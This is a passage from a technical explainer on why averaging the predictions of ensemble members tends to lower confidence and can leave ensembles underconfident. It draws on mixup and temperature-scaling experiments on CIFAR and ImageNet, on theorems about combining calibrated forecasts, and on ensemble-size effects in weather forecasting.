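If two members always give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, V is 0.04 and the ensemble's DC is 0.08 below their mean.

Half of this drop comes from better predictions and half from lower confidence. Averaging the members' probabilities reduces the halved Brier score by V and increases p(1 − p) by the same V. When members disagree more, the Brier score therefore improves more and the ensemble becomes less confident.

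The identity holds whatever the members' accuracy or calibration. A calibrated model has a DC of zero, so an average of calibrated members has a negative DC unless they all give the same probabilities. A DC of zero does not imply calibration, because overconfidence at some levels can cancel underconfidence at others. The identity does not imply that averaging raises ECE, because if the members are overconfident, a lower DC may bring the ensemble closer to calibration.

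### Thirty networks trained on few images

Rahaman and Thiery tested the effect with 30 networks per dataset. Most of their experiments used very small training sets, such as 1,000 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. With so few images, training 30 networks takes little compute, and calibration problems tend to be larger.

In the first set of reliability curves, the individual CIFAR-10 networks were underconfident, the CIFAR-100 networks were overconfident, and the networks for Imagewoof, a set of dog breeds from ImageNet, were nearly calibrated. In all three cases, the ensemble's curve of accuracy minus confidence lay above its members' curves. This upward shift brought the CIFAR-100 ensemble closer to calibration and moved the other two further away.

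A single network's confidence before averaging depends on its training as well as on the dataset. On four datasets, including CIFAR-100, stronger mixup generally made a single network less confident. With 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and ordinary augmentation such as flips and rotations, a single network had an ECE of 20.7%. Adding mixup reduced it to 7.0%. Averaging 30 networks trained with mixup raised it to 13.9%, this time because the ensemble was underconfident.

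With mixup, averaging increased both accuracy and ECE on all five of the datasets in this table:

| Dataset and training images | Accuracy, one network | Accuracy, ensemble | ECE, one network | ECE, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1,000 | 66.5% | 70.7% | 7.3% | 13.9% |
| CIFAR-100, 5,000 | 46.8% | 55.3% | 5.4% | 17.8% |
| Retinal photographs, 5,000 | 61.3% | 64.4% | 3.0% | 4.9% |
| Imagenette, 1,000 | 78.7% | 80.9% | 14.5% | 18.2% |
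| Handwritten digits, 500 | 89.3% | 90.5% | 6.4% | 8.4% |

The Brier score improved every time, and on CIFAR-10 it fell from 0.464 to 0.431. On the scores that Lakshminarayanan and colleagues used alone, the ensembles would have seemed better in every respect.

The CIFAR-10 figures give a rough estimate of how much higher accuracy and lower confidence each add to underconfidence. If the single networks and the ensemble were underconfident in every bin, their mean confidence is accuracy minus ECE, or about 59% for a single network and 57% for the ensemble. Accuracy rose by about 4 percentage points while confidence fell by about 2, so the gain in accuracy accounts for more of the increase in underconfidence. When accuracy rises, an ensemble can become more underconfident even if its confidence hardly changes.

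The effect does not require a small training set. Rahaman and Thiery also trained networks on all 50,000 CIFAR-100 images without mixup. These members were overconfident, with an accuracy of 70.8% and an ECE of 9.8%. Averaging them raised accuracy to 78.4% and lowered ECE to 5.9%. Calibrating each member separately with temperature scaling reduced the members' ECE to 2.1%. When these calibrated members were averaged, accuracy stayed at 78.4%, but the ensemble's ECE was 13.2%.

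Even in the first case, averaging probably lowered confidence too far. ECE is at least as large as the overall difference between accuracy and mean confidence, so the original members' mean confidence was at most 80.6%. Averaging cannot raise mean confidence, and the ensemble's accuracy was 78.4%, so the ensemble was overconfident by at most 2.2 points overall. Since its ECE was 5.9%, it must have been underconfident in some bins. Averaging still improved calibration because the members' overconfidence was larger than the ensemble's underconfidence.

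Rahaman and Thiery say that nearly all early studies used mildly overconfident members like these, which would explain why researchers came to see good calibration as a property of ensembles. They propose averaging the members' predictions first and then rescaling the result with a single temperature.

### SWAG and MC-dropout

The inequality applies to any average of probabilities, even when the members are not trained separately. Rahaman and Thiery tested two methods of this kind, SWAG and MC-dropout, with mixup on the full CIFAR training sets. SWAG draws several sets of weights from a distribution fitted to the weights that one training run passes through. MC-dropout trains one network and runs it several times on each image, switching off a different random part of it each time. They compared each method's average with 20 individual models.

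| Dataset | Method | ECE, individual models | ECE, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SWAG | 3.17% | 4.36% |
| CIFAR-10 | MC-dropout | 6.55% | 7.59% |
| CIFAR-100 | SWAG | 3.34% | 5.49% |
| CIFAR-100 | MC-dropout | 4.92% | 9.05% |

ECE rose in all four cases, by about 1 point on CIFAR-10 and by 2 to 4 points on CIFAR-100, which is consistent with the inequality. The size of the increase depends on how much the individual models disagree and on how much averaging improves their accuracy. These two effects cannot be separated using these ECE figures alone.

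### Mixup in larger networks

Wen, Jerfel and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation Can Harm Your Calibration*, independently found the same problem. They trained WideResNet 28-10, a wide convolutional network with 28 layers, on the CIFAR datasets rather than on subsets of a few thousand images. Other researchers had found that mixup and ensembles each improve calibration, so the team expected the combination to improve it further.

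Adding mixup to deep ensembles of four networks raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 96.66% to 97.11%, but ECE rose from 0.78% to 6.15%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose from 82.7% to 83.9% and ECE from 2.1% to 9.4%.

The ECE on CIFAR-10 must be mostly due to underconfidence, because the ensemble was wrong on only 2.89% of the images. Even if it had given every prediction a confidence of 1, it would have been overconfident by only 2.89 points, less than half of the ECE. If it was underconfident in every bin, its mean confidence was about 91%.

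The team also tested MC-dropout and BatchEnsemble, a method that needs fewer computing resources and whose members share most of their weights. Each member multiplies a layer's shared weights by its own small set of factors. Mixup raised the ECE of a four-member BatchEnsemble from 1.8% to 6.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 2.8% to 9.7% on CIFAR-100. Two other estimators of calibration error, designed to reduce the bias in ECE, gave the same ranking of the methods on CIFAR-10.

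Wen and colleagues drew reliability curves on CIFAR-100 for a single network and a BatchEnsemble, each with and without mixup, to separate the effect of mixup from that of averaging. Only the two models with mixup were underconfident, and the BatchEnsemble was the more underconfident of the two. The team calls this compounding underconfidence. Mixup lowers each member's confidence, and averaging then widens the gap between accuracy and confidence.

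Their explanation is that both methods correct overconfidence. Blended labels are useful for a single network because it has no other members whose disagreement would lower its confidence. An ensemble already becomes less confident when its members disagree, so its labels need less softening. If this is right, other methods that soften labels should also worsen the calibration of ensembles. The team tested label smoothing on CIFAR-10 and found that ECE got worse for all three kinds of ensemble, particularly when smoothing moved 20% or more of the probability away from the true class.

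The effect was much smaller on ImageNet. With a 50-layer ResNet and BatchEnsemble, mixup raised accuracy from 77.0% to 77.5% and ECE from 2.0% to 2.1%. A change of 0.1 points in ECE hardly matters in practice, though Wen and colleagues count it as another example of the problem. The large increases on CIFAR therefore do not show how much mixup will harm calibration on another task.

### Applying mixup only to overconfident classes

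Wen and colleagues proposed a modified training method, CAMixup (confidence-adjusted mixup), because a network can be overconfident on some classes and underconfident on others. After each pass through the training data, CAMixup compares accuracy with mean confidence for each class, using 2,500 images held out from training. In the next pass, it applies mixup to every class except those whose accuracy is higher than their confidence.

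In a BatchEnsemble trained on CIFAR-10, CAMixup applied mixup to easy classes such as cars and ships in fewer than 10% of the 250 training passes, and to cats and dogs, which networks often confuse, in more than 80%. It therefore lowers confidence mainly where the network makes mistakes.

The table gives the results for deep ensembles of four networks. The corrupted images have 15 kinds of damage at five levels of severity.

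| Training | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 ECE | ECE, corrupted CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 ECE | ECE, corrupted CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mixup | 96.66% | 0.78% | 9.8% | 82.7% | 2.1% | 13.8% |
| Mixup | 97.11% | 6.15% | 8.0% | 83.9% | 9.4% | 8.9% |
| CAMixup | 96.95% | 1.92% | 4.4% | 83.7% | 5.2% | 8.6% |

CAMixup kept most of the gain in accuracy and removed most of the added calibration error on CIFAR-10. But on ordinary images, deep ensembles without mixup were still better calibrated. With BatchEnsemble, though, CAMixup had an ECE of 1.2% on CIFAR-10 and 2.3% on CIFAR-100, lower than with ordinary mixup or no mixup.

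Wen and colleagues suggest that deep ensembles are harder to correct because mixup makes them more underconfident. Judging by the inequality, a related reason is that the members train separately, so a rule that adjusts each member's confidence during training cannot account for the later effect of averaging. Even if CAMixup calibrated every member perfectly, their average could still be underconfident.

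Another option is AugMix, which combines several random distortions of a picture without softening its label. On CIFAR-10, it gave a deep ensemble 97.39% accuracy and an ECE of 0.59%, both better than with mixup or CAMixup. On CIFAR-100, it raised accuracy to 84.2% but worsened calibration, with an ECE of 5.1% compared with 2.1% for the plain ensemble. The AugMix ensemble may have been underconfident, because higher accuracy without a matching rise in confidence would produce this result.

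### The members' starting point

In both studies, averaging moves predictions toward underconfidence, and whether this helps depends on the members' calibration beforehand. Both also show that mixup can turn a helpful shift into a harmful one. To address this, Rahaman and Thiery correct the finished ensemble, while Wen and colleagues change how they train its members.

The results on corrupted images fit this account. Corruption pushes ensembles toward overconfidence, as it does single networks. The mixup ensembles of Wen and colleagues were worse calibrated than plain ensembles on ordinary images but better calibrated on corrupted ones, where their low confidence offset part of this overconfidence. Ovadia and colleagues also found the large advantage for ensembles on corrupted images.

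Corruption does not always make members overconfident enough for averaging to help. Rahaman and Thiery took networks trained with mixup on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and tested them on images with added noise. Compared with single networks, averaging raised accuracy from 59.4% to 64.6% but increased ECE from 6.6% to 15.1%.

Calibration can also vary within one test set. The same team sorted ordinary CIFAR-10 test images by their distance from the nearest training image, as measured by a separate network. Accuracy minus confidence was lower for the more distant images, whatever the amount of mixup. An ensemble that is underconfident on average may therefore be less underconfident, or even overconfident, on the images least like its training data.

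More recent studies have found that averaging can improve or worsen calibration. *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation* (2026) tested networks that outline brain tumors in scans. The networks were overconfident for every tumor region, and averaging three of them reduced ECE by about 1 percentage point.

McAfee and Barnes found the opposite in climate prediction. They trained three ensembles of 100 networks each on simulated ocean and wind data. The networks predicted which of four phases, from La Niña to El Niño, the Pacific would be in during each of the next 24 months. The members were well calibrated. Each ensemble had a higher ECE than almost all of its members, but the team still considered the ensembles well calibrated. The ensembles were underconfident mainly in forecasts a few months ahead, where the single networks were already slightly underconfident. The same bias appeared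 when the team trained separate ensembles of ten networks for different forecast lengths.

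## Calibrated members that form an underconfident ensemble

An ensemble can be underconfident even when each of its members is perfectly calibrated. Suppose a set of pictures contains equal numbers of cats and dogs, and two members each use a different clue, such as the ears or the tail. Each clue points to the right animal 80% of the time, for cats and dogs alike, and their errors are independent. Each member gives a probability of 0.8 to the animal its clue suggests, so each is calibrated.

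Both clues are right in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the pictures, and both are wrong in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. The members therefore agree on 68% of the pictures. On these their average is still 0.8, but the probability that they are right is

$$\frac{0.64}{0.64+0.04} \approx 0.94$$

On the other 32%, one member predicts "cat" and the other "dog". The average gives each animal 0.5, which is correct because each clue is wrong in half of these cases.

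| | Share of pictures | Ensemble's confidence | Ensemble's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members agree | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Members disagree | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| All pictures | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

The reliability diagram has one point on the diagonal and one well above it, and the ECE is about 0.096. The ensemble is no more accurate than either member, so in this example the underconfidence comes entirely from the fall in confidence.

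The average is too low because averaging doesn't count the second clue as additional evidence. A clue that is right 80% of the time multiplies the odds by 4. Two independent clues that agree raise even odds to 16 to 1, a probability of 0.94. An answer of 0.8 would be right if both members had used the same clue, because the second member would then add no evidence.

Most real cases lie between these two. Let d be the share of pictures on which the members disagree. Each member is right on half of those, so both members are right on 0.8 − d/2 of all pictures. When they agree, their accuracy is

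$$\frac{0.8 - d/2}{1-d}$$

This is 0.8 when d is 0 and rises with d, to 0.83 when the members disagree on 10% of the pictures and 0.94 when they disagree on 32%. Members of a deep ensemble classify the same pictures and usually learn from the same training data, so their errors overlap more than those of independent clues.

*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) gives an extreme example. Two calibrated members each give an event a probability of either 0.25 or 0.75, and they disagree half the time. When both give 0.25, the event never happens, and when both give 0.75, it always does. The paper also includes a simulation with two correlated inputs and a simple model fitted to each. The two models were nearly calibrated, but their average was much less well calibrated.

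However, they found no such difference on real credit data. Their miscalibration score, the mean squared distance between a forecast and its estimated calibrated value, was 0.012 for one model, 0.014 for another and 0.013 for the average of the two. This result does not contradict the simulation, because neither model was perfectly calibrated, but it suggests that the effect can be too small to matter.

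### The general theorem

Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved in *Combining probability forecasts* that if two or more different forecasts of a single event, such as rain, are each calibrated, any weighted average that gives weight to at least two of them is uncalibrated. The average also lacks sharpness, meaning its probabilities stay too far from 0 and 1.

A short proof uses the variance V from the previous section. Let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. When a calibrated member gives a probability of 0.8, y averages 0.8, so the product of y and the forecast averages 0.8 × 0.8. The same holds at every other level, so for member k

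$$E\left[y\,p^{(k)}\right] = E\left[(p^{(k)})^2\right]$$

Taking the mean over all K members gives

$$E\left[y\,\bar{p}\right] = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}E\left[(p^{(k)})^2\right] = E\left[\bar{p}^2\right] + V$$

If the average were calibrated too, the left side would equal E[p̄²], and V would have to be zero. That happens only if the members always give the same probability as each other. The same argument holds for unequal weights, with a weighted variance.

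The equation also gives the direction of the error. Suppose one plots the outcome against the averaged forecast and fits a straight line. Its slope is

$$1 + \frac{V}{\text{Var}(\bar{p})}$$

A calibrated forecast has a slope of 1. The average of the members' forecasts has a steeper slope, so its high forecasts tend to be too low and its low forecasts too high. In the two-clue example, V is about 0.029 and the variance of the average is about 0.061, which gives a slope of 1.47. The ensemble's probabilities for "cat" are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, while the corresponding true frequencies are 0.06, 0.5 and 0.94. The slope describes only the overall trend, so individual bins can deviate from it.

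Replacing 0.8 with 0.94 and 0.2 with 0.06 would repair the ensemble in this example. Such a repair isn't always possible, because averaging can give the same forecast to cases that need different ones. For example, member probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 average to 0.7, and so do 0.7 and 0.7. If the two members use independent clues and the prior odds are even, the correct probability is 0.90 in the first case and 0.84 in the second. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado treat this loss of information separately from miscalibration, because adjusting the averaged forecast can correct only the miscalibration.

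### Forecasts of continuous quantities

The same problem affects forecasts of quantities such as temperature, where a forecaster gives a whole probability distribution. Hora (2004), in *Probability Judgments for Continuous Quantities*, proved that averaging the distributions of well-calibrated experts can only make calibration worse, but found that it can improve calibration if the experts are overconfident. In data from training exercises, calibration improved rapidly as the number of experts rose from one to five or six, and only modestly after that.

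Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, extended Hora's theorem from two forecasts to any number and showed that the average of calibrated forecasts is too spread out. For each forecast, they take the probability it gave to values no higher than the one that occurred. If a forecaster gave a 30% chance to temperatures at or below the one observed, this number is 0.3. For a calibrated forecaster, these numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their variance is 1/12.

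A forecast's probability integral transform (PIT) value is the probability it gave to results at or below the actual outcome. For a calibrated member, these values are uniform between 0 and 1, with variance 1/12. The PIT value of an averaged forecast is the average of the members' values, so its variance is below 1/12 unless the members' values always coincide. Outcomes therefore fall near the middle of the combined distribution too often and in its tails too rarely. Gneiting and Ranjan also show that if every member's distribution is already too wide, every weighted average of them is too wide as well, so changing the weights cannot fix the problem.

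*A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) gives an example in which three forecasts each have an expected variance of 3.5. Averaging their distributions raises the expected variance to about 4.17, but the squared error of the combined forecast is only about 2.83. Averaging the forecasts' quantiles instead keeps the variance at 3.5, which is still too high because combining the forecasts makes them more accurate.

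### Why a gain in accuracy implies underconfidence

Ranjan and Gneiting's theorem does not directly cover a classifier's confidence when there are many classes, because the members' confidences may refer to different classes. Wu and Gales instead compare confidence with accuracy over the whole test set. Their first proposition is that if mean confidence equals accuracy for every member and for the ensemble, then the ensemble is no more accurate than its average member.

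The proof follows from the inequality in the previous section. With A and C again for the ensemble's accuracy and mean confidence, and A_m and C_m for the members' averages,

$$A = C \le C_m = A_m$$

The two equalities are the assumptions, and the middle step holds because averaging the members' predictions cannot raise mean confidence. If the members favor different classes on any image, C is strictly lower than C_m, so a calibrated ensemble would have to be less accurate than its average member.

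Engineers build ensembles to gain accuracy, so the useful case is the reverse. If the members meet the condition and the ensemble is more accurate than they are on average, then

$$A - C \ge A - A_m > 0$$

The ensemble is underconfident overall by at least the amount of accuracy it gains.

Rahaman and Thiery calibrated each of their CIFAR-100 networks before averaging them. Averaging raised accuracy by 7.6 percentage points, while the members' mean confidence exceeded their accuracy by at most their ECE of 2.1 points. The accuracy gain therefore left the ensemble underconfident by at least 5.5 points, which accounts for part of its measured ECE of 13.2%. The rest must have other sources, such as the fall in confidence where members disagree.

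### What the proposition leaves open

Wu and Gales call a model globally top-label calibrated if, over the whole test set, its mean confidence in the predicted class (the top label) equals its accuracy. A model that is calibrated at every level of confidence also meets this condition, so the proposition covers fully calibrated members. But the proposition does not show where on the reliability diagram the ensemble is underconfident.

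The argument applies to a single bin only if the members are calibrated on the images in that bin. Calibrated members generally aren't, because each is calibrated on its own groups of images. In the two-clue example, a member is right on 80% of the images to which it gives 0.8. It is right on 94% of those where both members agree and on 50% of the others. The member's reliability diagram mixes these two groups, but the ensemble's diagram separates them. Wu and Gales say that the general case still lacks a final theoretical answer.

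An ensemble is provably calibrated if all its members are calibrated on the same groups of inputs, at every probability level and for every class. This exception is trivial because the members then all make the same predictions, so averaging changes nothing. For example, every member would give "cat" a probability of 0.8 on one shared set of images, 0.7 on another, and so on.

Another of their propositions shows that members' calibration does not determine the ensemble's when there are more than two classes. A member's confidence is the probability it gives its top class, but the ensemble's confidence also depends on how each member divides the remaining probability among the other classes. In the previous section's example of three members, the second gives "dog" 0.6, "cat" 0.3 and "toad" 0.1. If it moves the 0.1 from "toad" to "cat", its prediction and confidence stay the same. The ensemble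 still predicts "cat", but its confidence rises from 0.60 to 0.63. The ensemble's accuracy is the same in both cases, so its mean confidence can match its accuracy in at most one.

### Class frequencies survive averaging

Averaging the members' predictions does preserve a weak form of calibration. Wu and Gales call a model globally calibrated if its mean probability for every class matches that class's frequency, and they prove that averaging preserves this property. For example, if 30% of the images show cats and each member gives "cat" a mean probability of 0.3 over the whole set, the ensemble's mean probability for "cat" is also 0.3. This holds because the mean probability of a fixed class is a plain average, so averaging over members first or images first gives the same result. Confidence behaves differently because it is the probability of the class that each model rates most probable,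 and that class can differ between models.

In the two-clue example, both members and the ensemble give "cat" a mean probability of 0.5, which matches the actual share of cats. Comparing only the mean prediction with the actual share would therefore not reveal that the ensemble is underconfident.

Wu and Gales illustrate the difference with a simulation of one million inputs, four classes and ten members. Each input has its own true class probabilities. Each member pairs the inputs at random, so the pairs differ between members, and it gives both inputs in a pair the mean of their true probabilities. This makes every member perfectly calibrated.

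Averaging the members largely cancels out the effects of the random partners. The ensemble's probability for a class is then about half the input's true probability plus half the class's overall frequency of 0.25. If the true probability is 0.9, the ensemble gives about 0.45 + 0.125, or 0.58. Its probabilities are therefore too close to 0.25, even though their average for each class matches that class's overall frequency. With a single bin for the whole dataset, the calibration error over all class probabilities falls to zero, but the error for the predicted class does not.

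### The experiments on CIFAR-100

Wu and Gales trained four network designs on 45,000 CIFAR-100 images, kept 5,000 for fitting temperatures and tested on 10,000. One design was LeNet, the small network from 1998. The other three were much deeper: a WideResNet and two versions of DenseNet, a convolutional network in which each layer also receives the outputs of earlier layers. The table compares a single network of each design with an ensemble, before any correction.

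| Design | Accuracy, one network | Accuracy, ensemble | ECE, one network | ECE, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 42.1% | 49.2% | 2.9% | 11.6% |
| DenseNet-100 | 76.0% | 81.3% | 11.7% | 2.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 78.9% | 82.7% | 9.4% | 1.6% |
| WideResNet | 80.1% | 83.5% | 4.8% | 3.2% |

Averaging reduced ECE for the three deeper designs but quadrupled it for LeNet, which was the best calibrated as a single network. On CIFAR-10, LeNet's ECE rose from 2.1% to 9.2%, while that of the deeper designs fell again. Wu and Gales attribute the difference to LeNet being less overconfident.

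This comparison mixes calibrated and overconfident members, so the team also calibrated the members before averaging, dividing all their logits by one shared temperature. They measured the ECE of the members and the ensemble over a range of temperatures, then drew reliability curves for LeNet, DenseNet and WideResNet at the temperature that was best for the members. The ensemble's curve lay above the diagonal for all three designs. The first proposition predicts this underconfidence, since the ensembles were also more accurate than their members.

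The temperature that gave the lowest ECE was consistently lower for the ensemble than for its members. The lower temperature offsets the confidence lost in averaging, so the members are overconfident at the ensemble's best temperature. The ensemble's accuracy hardly changed over a wide range of temperatures, so the choice of temperature mainly affects calibration.

Combining different designs can make underconfidence worse. Wu and Gales built an ensemble of networks for each of the four designs, calibrated each ensemble's averaged predictions, and averaged the four results with equal weights. The combination had an accuracy of 83.3% and an ECE of 12.2%. The mean accuracy of the four ensembles was about 74%, because LeNet's was low. By the proposition, the combination should be underconfident by roughly 9 points, which is most of the measured ECE.

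A calibrated LeNet correctly has low confidence, but giving it a quarter of the weight lowers the confidence of a combination that is nearly as accurate as the best design. Without LeNet, the ECE was 1.9%. Keeping LeNet but fitting the weights to held-out data reduced its weight to 0.02 and gave an ECE of 2.2%. Both combinations still had reliability curves slightly above the diagonal.

McAfee and Barnes cite the same inequality to explain why their well-calibrated climate networks formed underconfident ensembles. Temperature scaling, with a separate temperature for each forecast length, brought the ensembles' ECEs within the range of the individual members' ECEs.

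Calibrating the members can still help when combining their predictions. *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift* (2022) combines a standard model with a more robust one. It proves that, if both are calibrated and the classes are equally common, the ensemble is the best way to combine their predictions on ordinary data. Without calibration, an overconfident model could outweigh a better-calibrated one even where it is less reliable. The proof requires a stricter form of calibration than agreement between confidence and accuracy, and it covers how well the ensemble predicts, not how well calibrated it is.

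## How confidence changes as members are added

When an ensemble averages its members' probabilities, its confidence falls or stays level as members are added. Its accuracy usually rises, so a calibrated ensemble would become more confident. Averaging the logits can raise confidence, and summing them can push it close to 1. Weather forecasters often use the share of members that predict an event as its probability, which makes the probabilities from small ensembles too extreme.

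### Why averaging more probabilities cannot raise expected confidence

The earlier inequality compares an ensemble with its single members, and the same reasoning applies when comparing an ensemble of M + 1 members with one of M members (M now counts members, not bins). Suppose the members are interchangeable, meaning that any M of them behave statistically like any other M. This holds for networks that share a design, a training set and a training method, and differ only in their random starting weights.

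Leave out each of the M + 1 members in turn and average the other M. Write p̄₋ⱼ for the average without member j. Each member appears in M of these leave-one-out averages with a weight of 1/M, so the mean of the leave-one-out averages is the average of all M + 1 members:

$$\bar p_{M+1} = \frac{1}{M+1}\sum_{j=1}^{M+1}\bar p_{-j}$$

Applying the earlier inequality to these averages gives

$$\max_c\, \bar p_{M+1,c} \;\le\; \frac{1}{M+1}\sum_{j=1}^{M+1}\max_c\, \bar p_{-j,c}$$

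Every term on the right is the confidence of an ensemble with M members. Because the members are interchangeable, all these terms have the same expected value, C_M. Taking expectations on both sides gives C_{M+1} ≤ C_M, so adding a member never raises expected confidence. As M grows, expected confidence approaches the confidence of an average over every network the training method could produce.

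The result concerns expected confidence, so adding a particular member can still raise an ensemble's confidence. In the earlier example, three members gave "cat" probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.8. The first two alone have a confidence of 0.5, and adding the third raises it to 0.6. The first and third alone have a confidence of 0.75, and adding the second lowers it to 0.6. Mean confidence is about 0.7 for single members and 0.6 for pairs, and the full ensemble also has a confidence of 0.6. The last two values are equal because no pair gives "cat" a probability below 0.5.

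The argument also fails if later members differ systematically from earlier ones. For example, adding more confident networks to an ensemble of cautious ones can raise the ensemble's confidence.

By the same argument, the log loss and Brier score of the averaged prediction are never worse than the mean of the members' scores. If the members are interchangeable, neither score can get worse in expectation as the ensemble grows, even if calibration does.

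### One, three and five clues

The earlier example extends to more than two members, each with an independent clue that is right 80% of the time and a confidence of 0.8. An odd number of members avoids ties.

With three members, all the clues agree on 52% of the pictures, and the average is 0.8. On the other 48%, two clues agree and one differs, so the average is (0.8 + 0.8 + 0.2)/3 = 0.6. Mean confidence is therefore 0.52 × 0.8 + 0.48 × 0.6 = 0.704, while the majority is right on 89.6% of the pictures.

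| Members | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Accuracy minus confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.000 |
| 3 | 0.704 | 0.896 | +0.192 |
| 5 | 0.689 | 0.942 | +0.253 |
| Very many | 0.680 | 1.000 | +0.320 |

The last row follows from the share of clues that are right. On a picture of a cat, about 80% of a large set of clues point to "cat", so the majority is almost always right and the average probability of "cat" approaches 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

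A calibrated ensemble's mean confidence equals its accuracy, so it would have to rise from 0.800 to 0.896 and then to 0.942 as members are added. When three clues agree, the correct probability is 0.985, and when five agree it is 0.999. The average of the members' probabilities stays at 0.8 in both cases, because it cannot exceed the highest probability any member gives.

Real networks share many mistakes, so the accuracy of their ensembles levels off below 100%.

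### Most of the shift comes from the first few members

The deviation-from-calibration score (DC) gives the speed of the change. Averaging lowers it by 2V, where V is the variance of the members' probabilities. If the members train independently on the same data, the expected variance among M of them is

$$E[V_M] = \left(1 - \frac{1}{M}\right)V_\infty$$

where V∞ is the variance across all the networks that the training method could produce. Two members therefore cause half of the total expected drop in DC, five cause four fifths and ten cause nine tenths. With more than two classes, the same factor applies to the variances summed over classes.

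As members are added, the Brier score improves in proportion to the drop in DC, because averaging lowers both by the same variance. Stopping at five members to limit underconfidence avoids a fifth of the drop in DC but also loses a fifth of the available improvement in the Brier score. This is consistent with McAfee and Barnes's climate ensembles, which were underconfident with both ten and 100 members.

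### Averaging and adding logits

In a two-class problem, let z be the logit in favor of the first class, that is, the log of its odds. The class's probability is

$$s(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Averaging logits means taking the mean of z over the members and then applying s once. Suppose all the members favor the first class, and each member's logit is equally likely to be 0.5 or 3.5, giving a probability of 0.622 or 0.971. A single member's expected confidence is then 0.797.

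With two members, the mean logit is 0.5 a quarter of the time, 2 half of the time and 3.5 a quarter of the time. Since s(2) = 0.881, expected confidence is 0.25 × 0.622 + 0.5 × 0.881 + 0.25 × 0.971 = 0.839. With many members, the mean logit approaches 2 and confidence approaches 0.881. If probabilities are averaged instead, expected confidence is 0.797 for every ensemble size, because all the members favor the same class.

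The difference arises because s flattens above z = 0, which makes the probability at the mean logit higher than the mean of the probabilities. The leave-one-out argument then applies in reverse, so expected confidence rises or stays level as each member is added.

Averaging logits can lower confidence when members disagree on the class. If one member has a logit of 2 and another has a logit of −2, each has a confidence of 0.881, but their mean logit is 0 and the ensemble's confidence is 0.5. On a test set where members agree on some images and disagree on others, averaging logits can raise or lower mean confidence.

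Averaging logits also gives the ensembles of independent clues hardly more confidence than averaging probabilities does. Mean confidence is 0.710 with three members and 0.698 with five. When all the clues agree, they have the same logit, so the ensemble's confidence is again 0.8. Averaging logits, like averaging probabilities, doesn't count a second member as additional evidence.

If each member relies on an independent clue and the classes are equally common, adding the members' logits gives the correct confidence, because it multiplies their odds. A clue that is right 80% of the time has a logit of 1.39, so three agreeing clues have a total logit of 4.16, which corresponds to a probability of 0.985. An ensemble combined this way is perfectly calibrated at every size. If the classes are not equally common, the total should include their starting odds only once, rather than once per member.

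Adding the members' logits makes the ensemble far too confident when the members share their evidence. Five members that all use the same clue would give a confidence of 0.999 but be right only 80% of the time. In the example with logits of 0.5 and 3.5, adding logits raises expected confidence to 0.924 with two members and towards 1 with more, whether or not each member has evidence that the others lack.

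Adding the logits of M members gives the same result as averaging them and then applying a temperature of 1/M. The right temperature for real networks depends on how much their errors overlap and how confident the individual members are, so one has to estimate it from data.

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, note that recent theoretical work favors averaging logits, but that probability averaging remains the most common method for deep ensembles. Anyone reporting that an ensemble became more confident as it grew should therefore name the combination rule. Plain probability averaging of interchangeable members cannot raise expected confidence above that of a single member, even when the members are underconfident. If the ensemble's expected confidence is higher, the engineers may have combined logits, refitted a temperature or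 added members that were already more confident.

### Vote shares and weather ensembles

One can also ignore the members' probabilities and count votes. If seven of ten members predict rain, the forecast is 70%. A single member always gives 0% or 100%, and ten members can give only multiples of 10%.

The monotonicity result also applies to vote shares, because a vote is a prediction that gives one class a probability of 1, and a vote share is an average of such predictions. If each member independently votes for a given class with probability 0.7, the expected share of the leading class is 1 with one member, 0.79 with three and 0.75 with five, and it approaches 0.7 as more members are added.

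Whether 0.7 is the right answer depends on what the members represent. In weather forecasting, the members are simulations of how the weather might develop, usually from slightly different starting conditions. If the system is reliable, the real weather behaves like one more member. The correct probability of rain is then the share of simulations that would show rain if their number were unlimited, and a small ensemble only estimates that share.

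The error in this estimate flattens the reliability diagram. Let π be the true probability on a given day and p the share of M members that predict the event. Then p equals π plus random noise with variance π(1 − π)/M. Days with a very high p include many where chance raised it, so the event happens less often than p suggests. The opposite holds for a very low p. The slope of the observed frequency against p is

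$$\frac{\text{Var}(\pi)}{\text{Var}(\pi) + E[\pi(1-\pi)]/M}$$

Suppose the true probability π is 0.3 on half the days and 0.5 on the other half. The variance of π is 0.01 and the mean of π(1 − π) is 0.23, so the slope is 0.30 with ten members and 0.81 with 100. A slope below 1 means the forecasts are too extreme. Averaging calibrated probabilities produces a slope above 1, because the averaged forecasts are not extreme enough.

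Spaeth and Roberts (2026), in *Ensemble size effects on conditional reliability estimates*, derive this formula and show how to estimate the expected slope from the forecasts alone. They replace the noise variance for each case with p(1 − p)/(M − 1) and compare the mean of these values with the variance of p. They note that Richardson described the flattening in 2001, but his formulas required an assumption about how the true probabilities vary.

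The method was tested on ten-member temperature forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. These gave the probability that the average temperature of a week, four weeks ahead, would fall in the middle or upper third of its usual range. For the upper third, the measured slope was 0.592 and the expected slope 0.586. For the middle third, both were 0.128. The size of the ensemble is enough to explain even this low slope, which looks like a serious fault in the forecasts.

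The middle third has the lower slope because its true probability varies less. A warm spell moves probability from the lower third to the upper third and changes the middle third only slightly, so noise makes up more of the variation in forecasts for the middle third.

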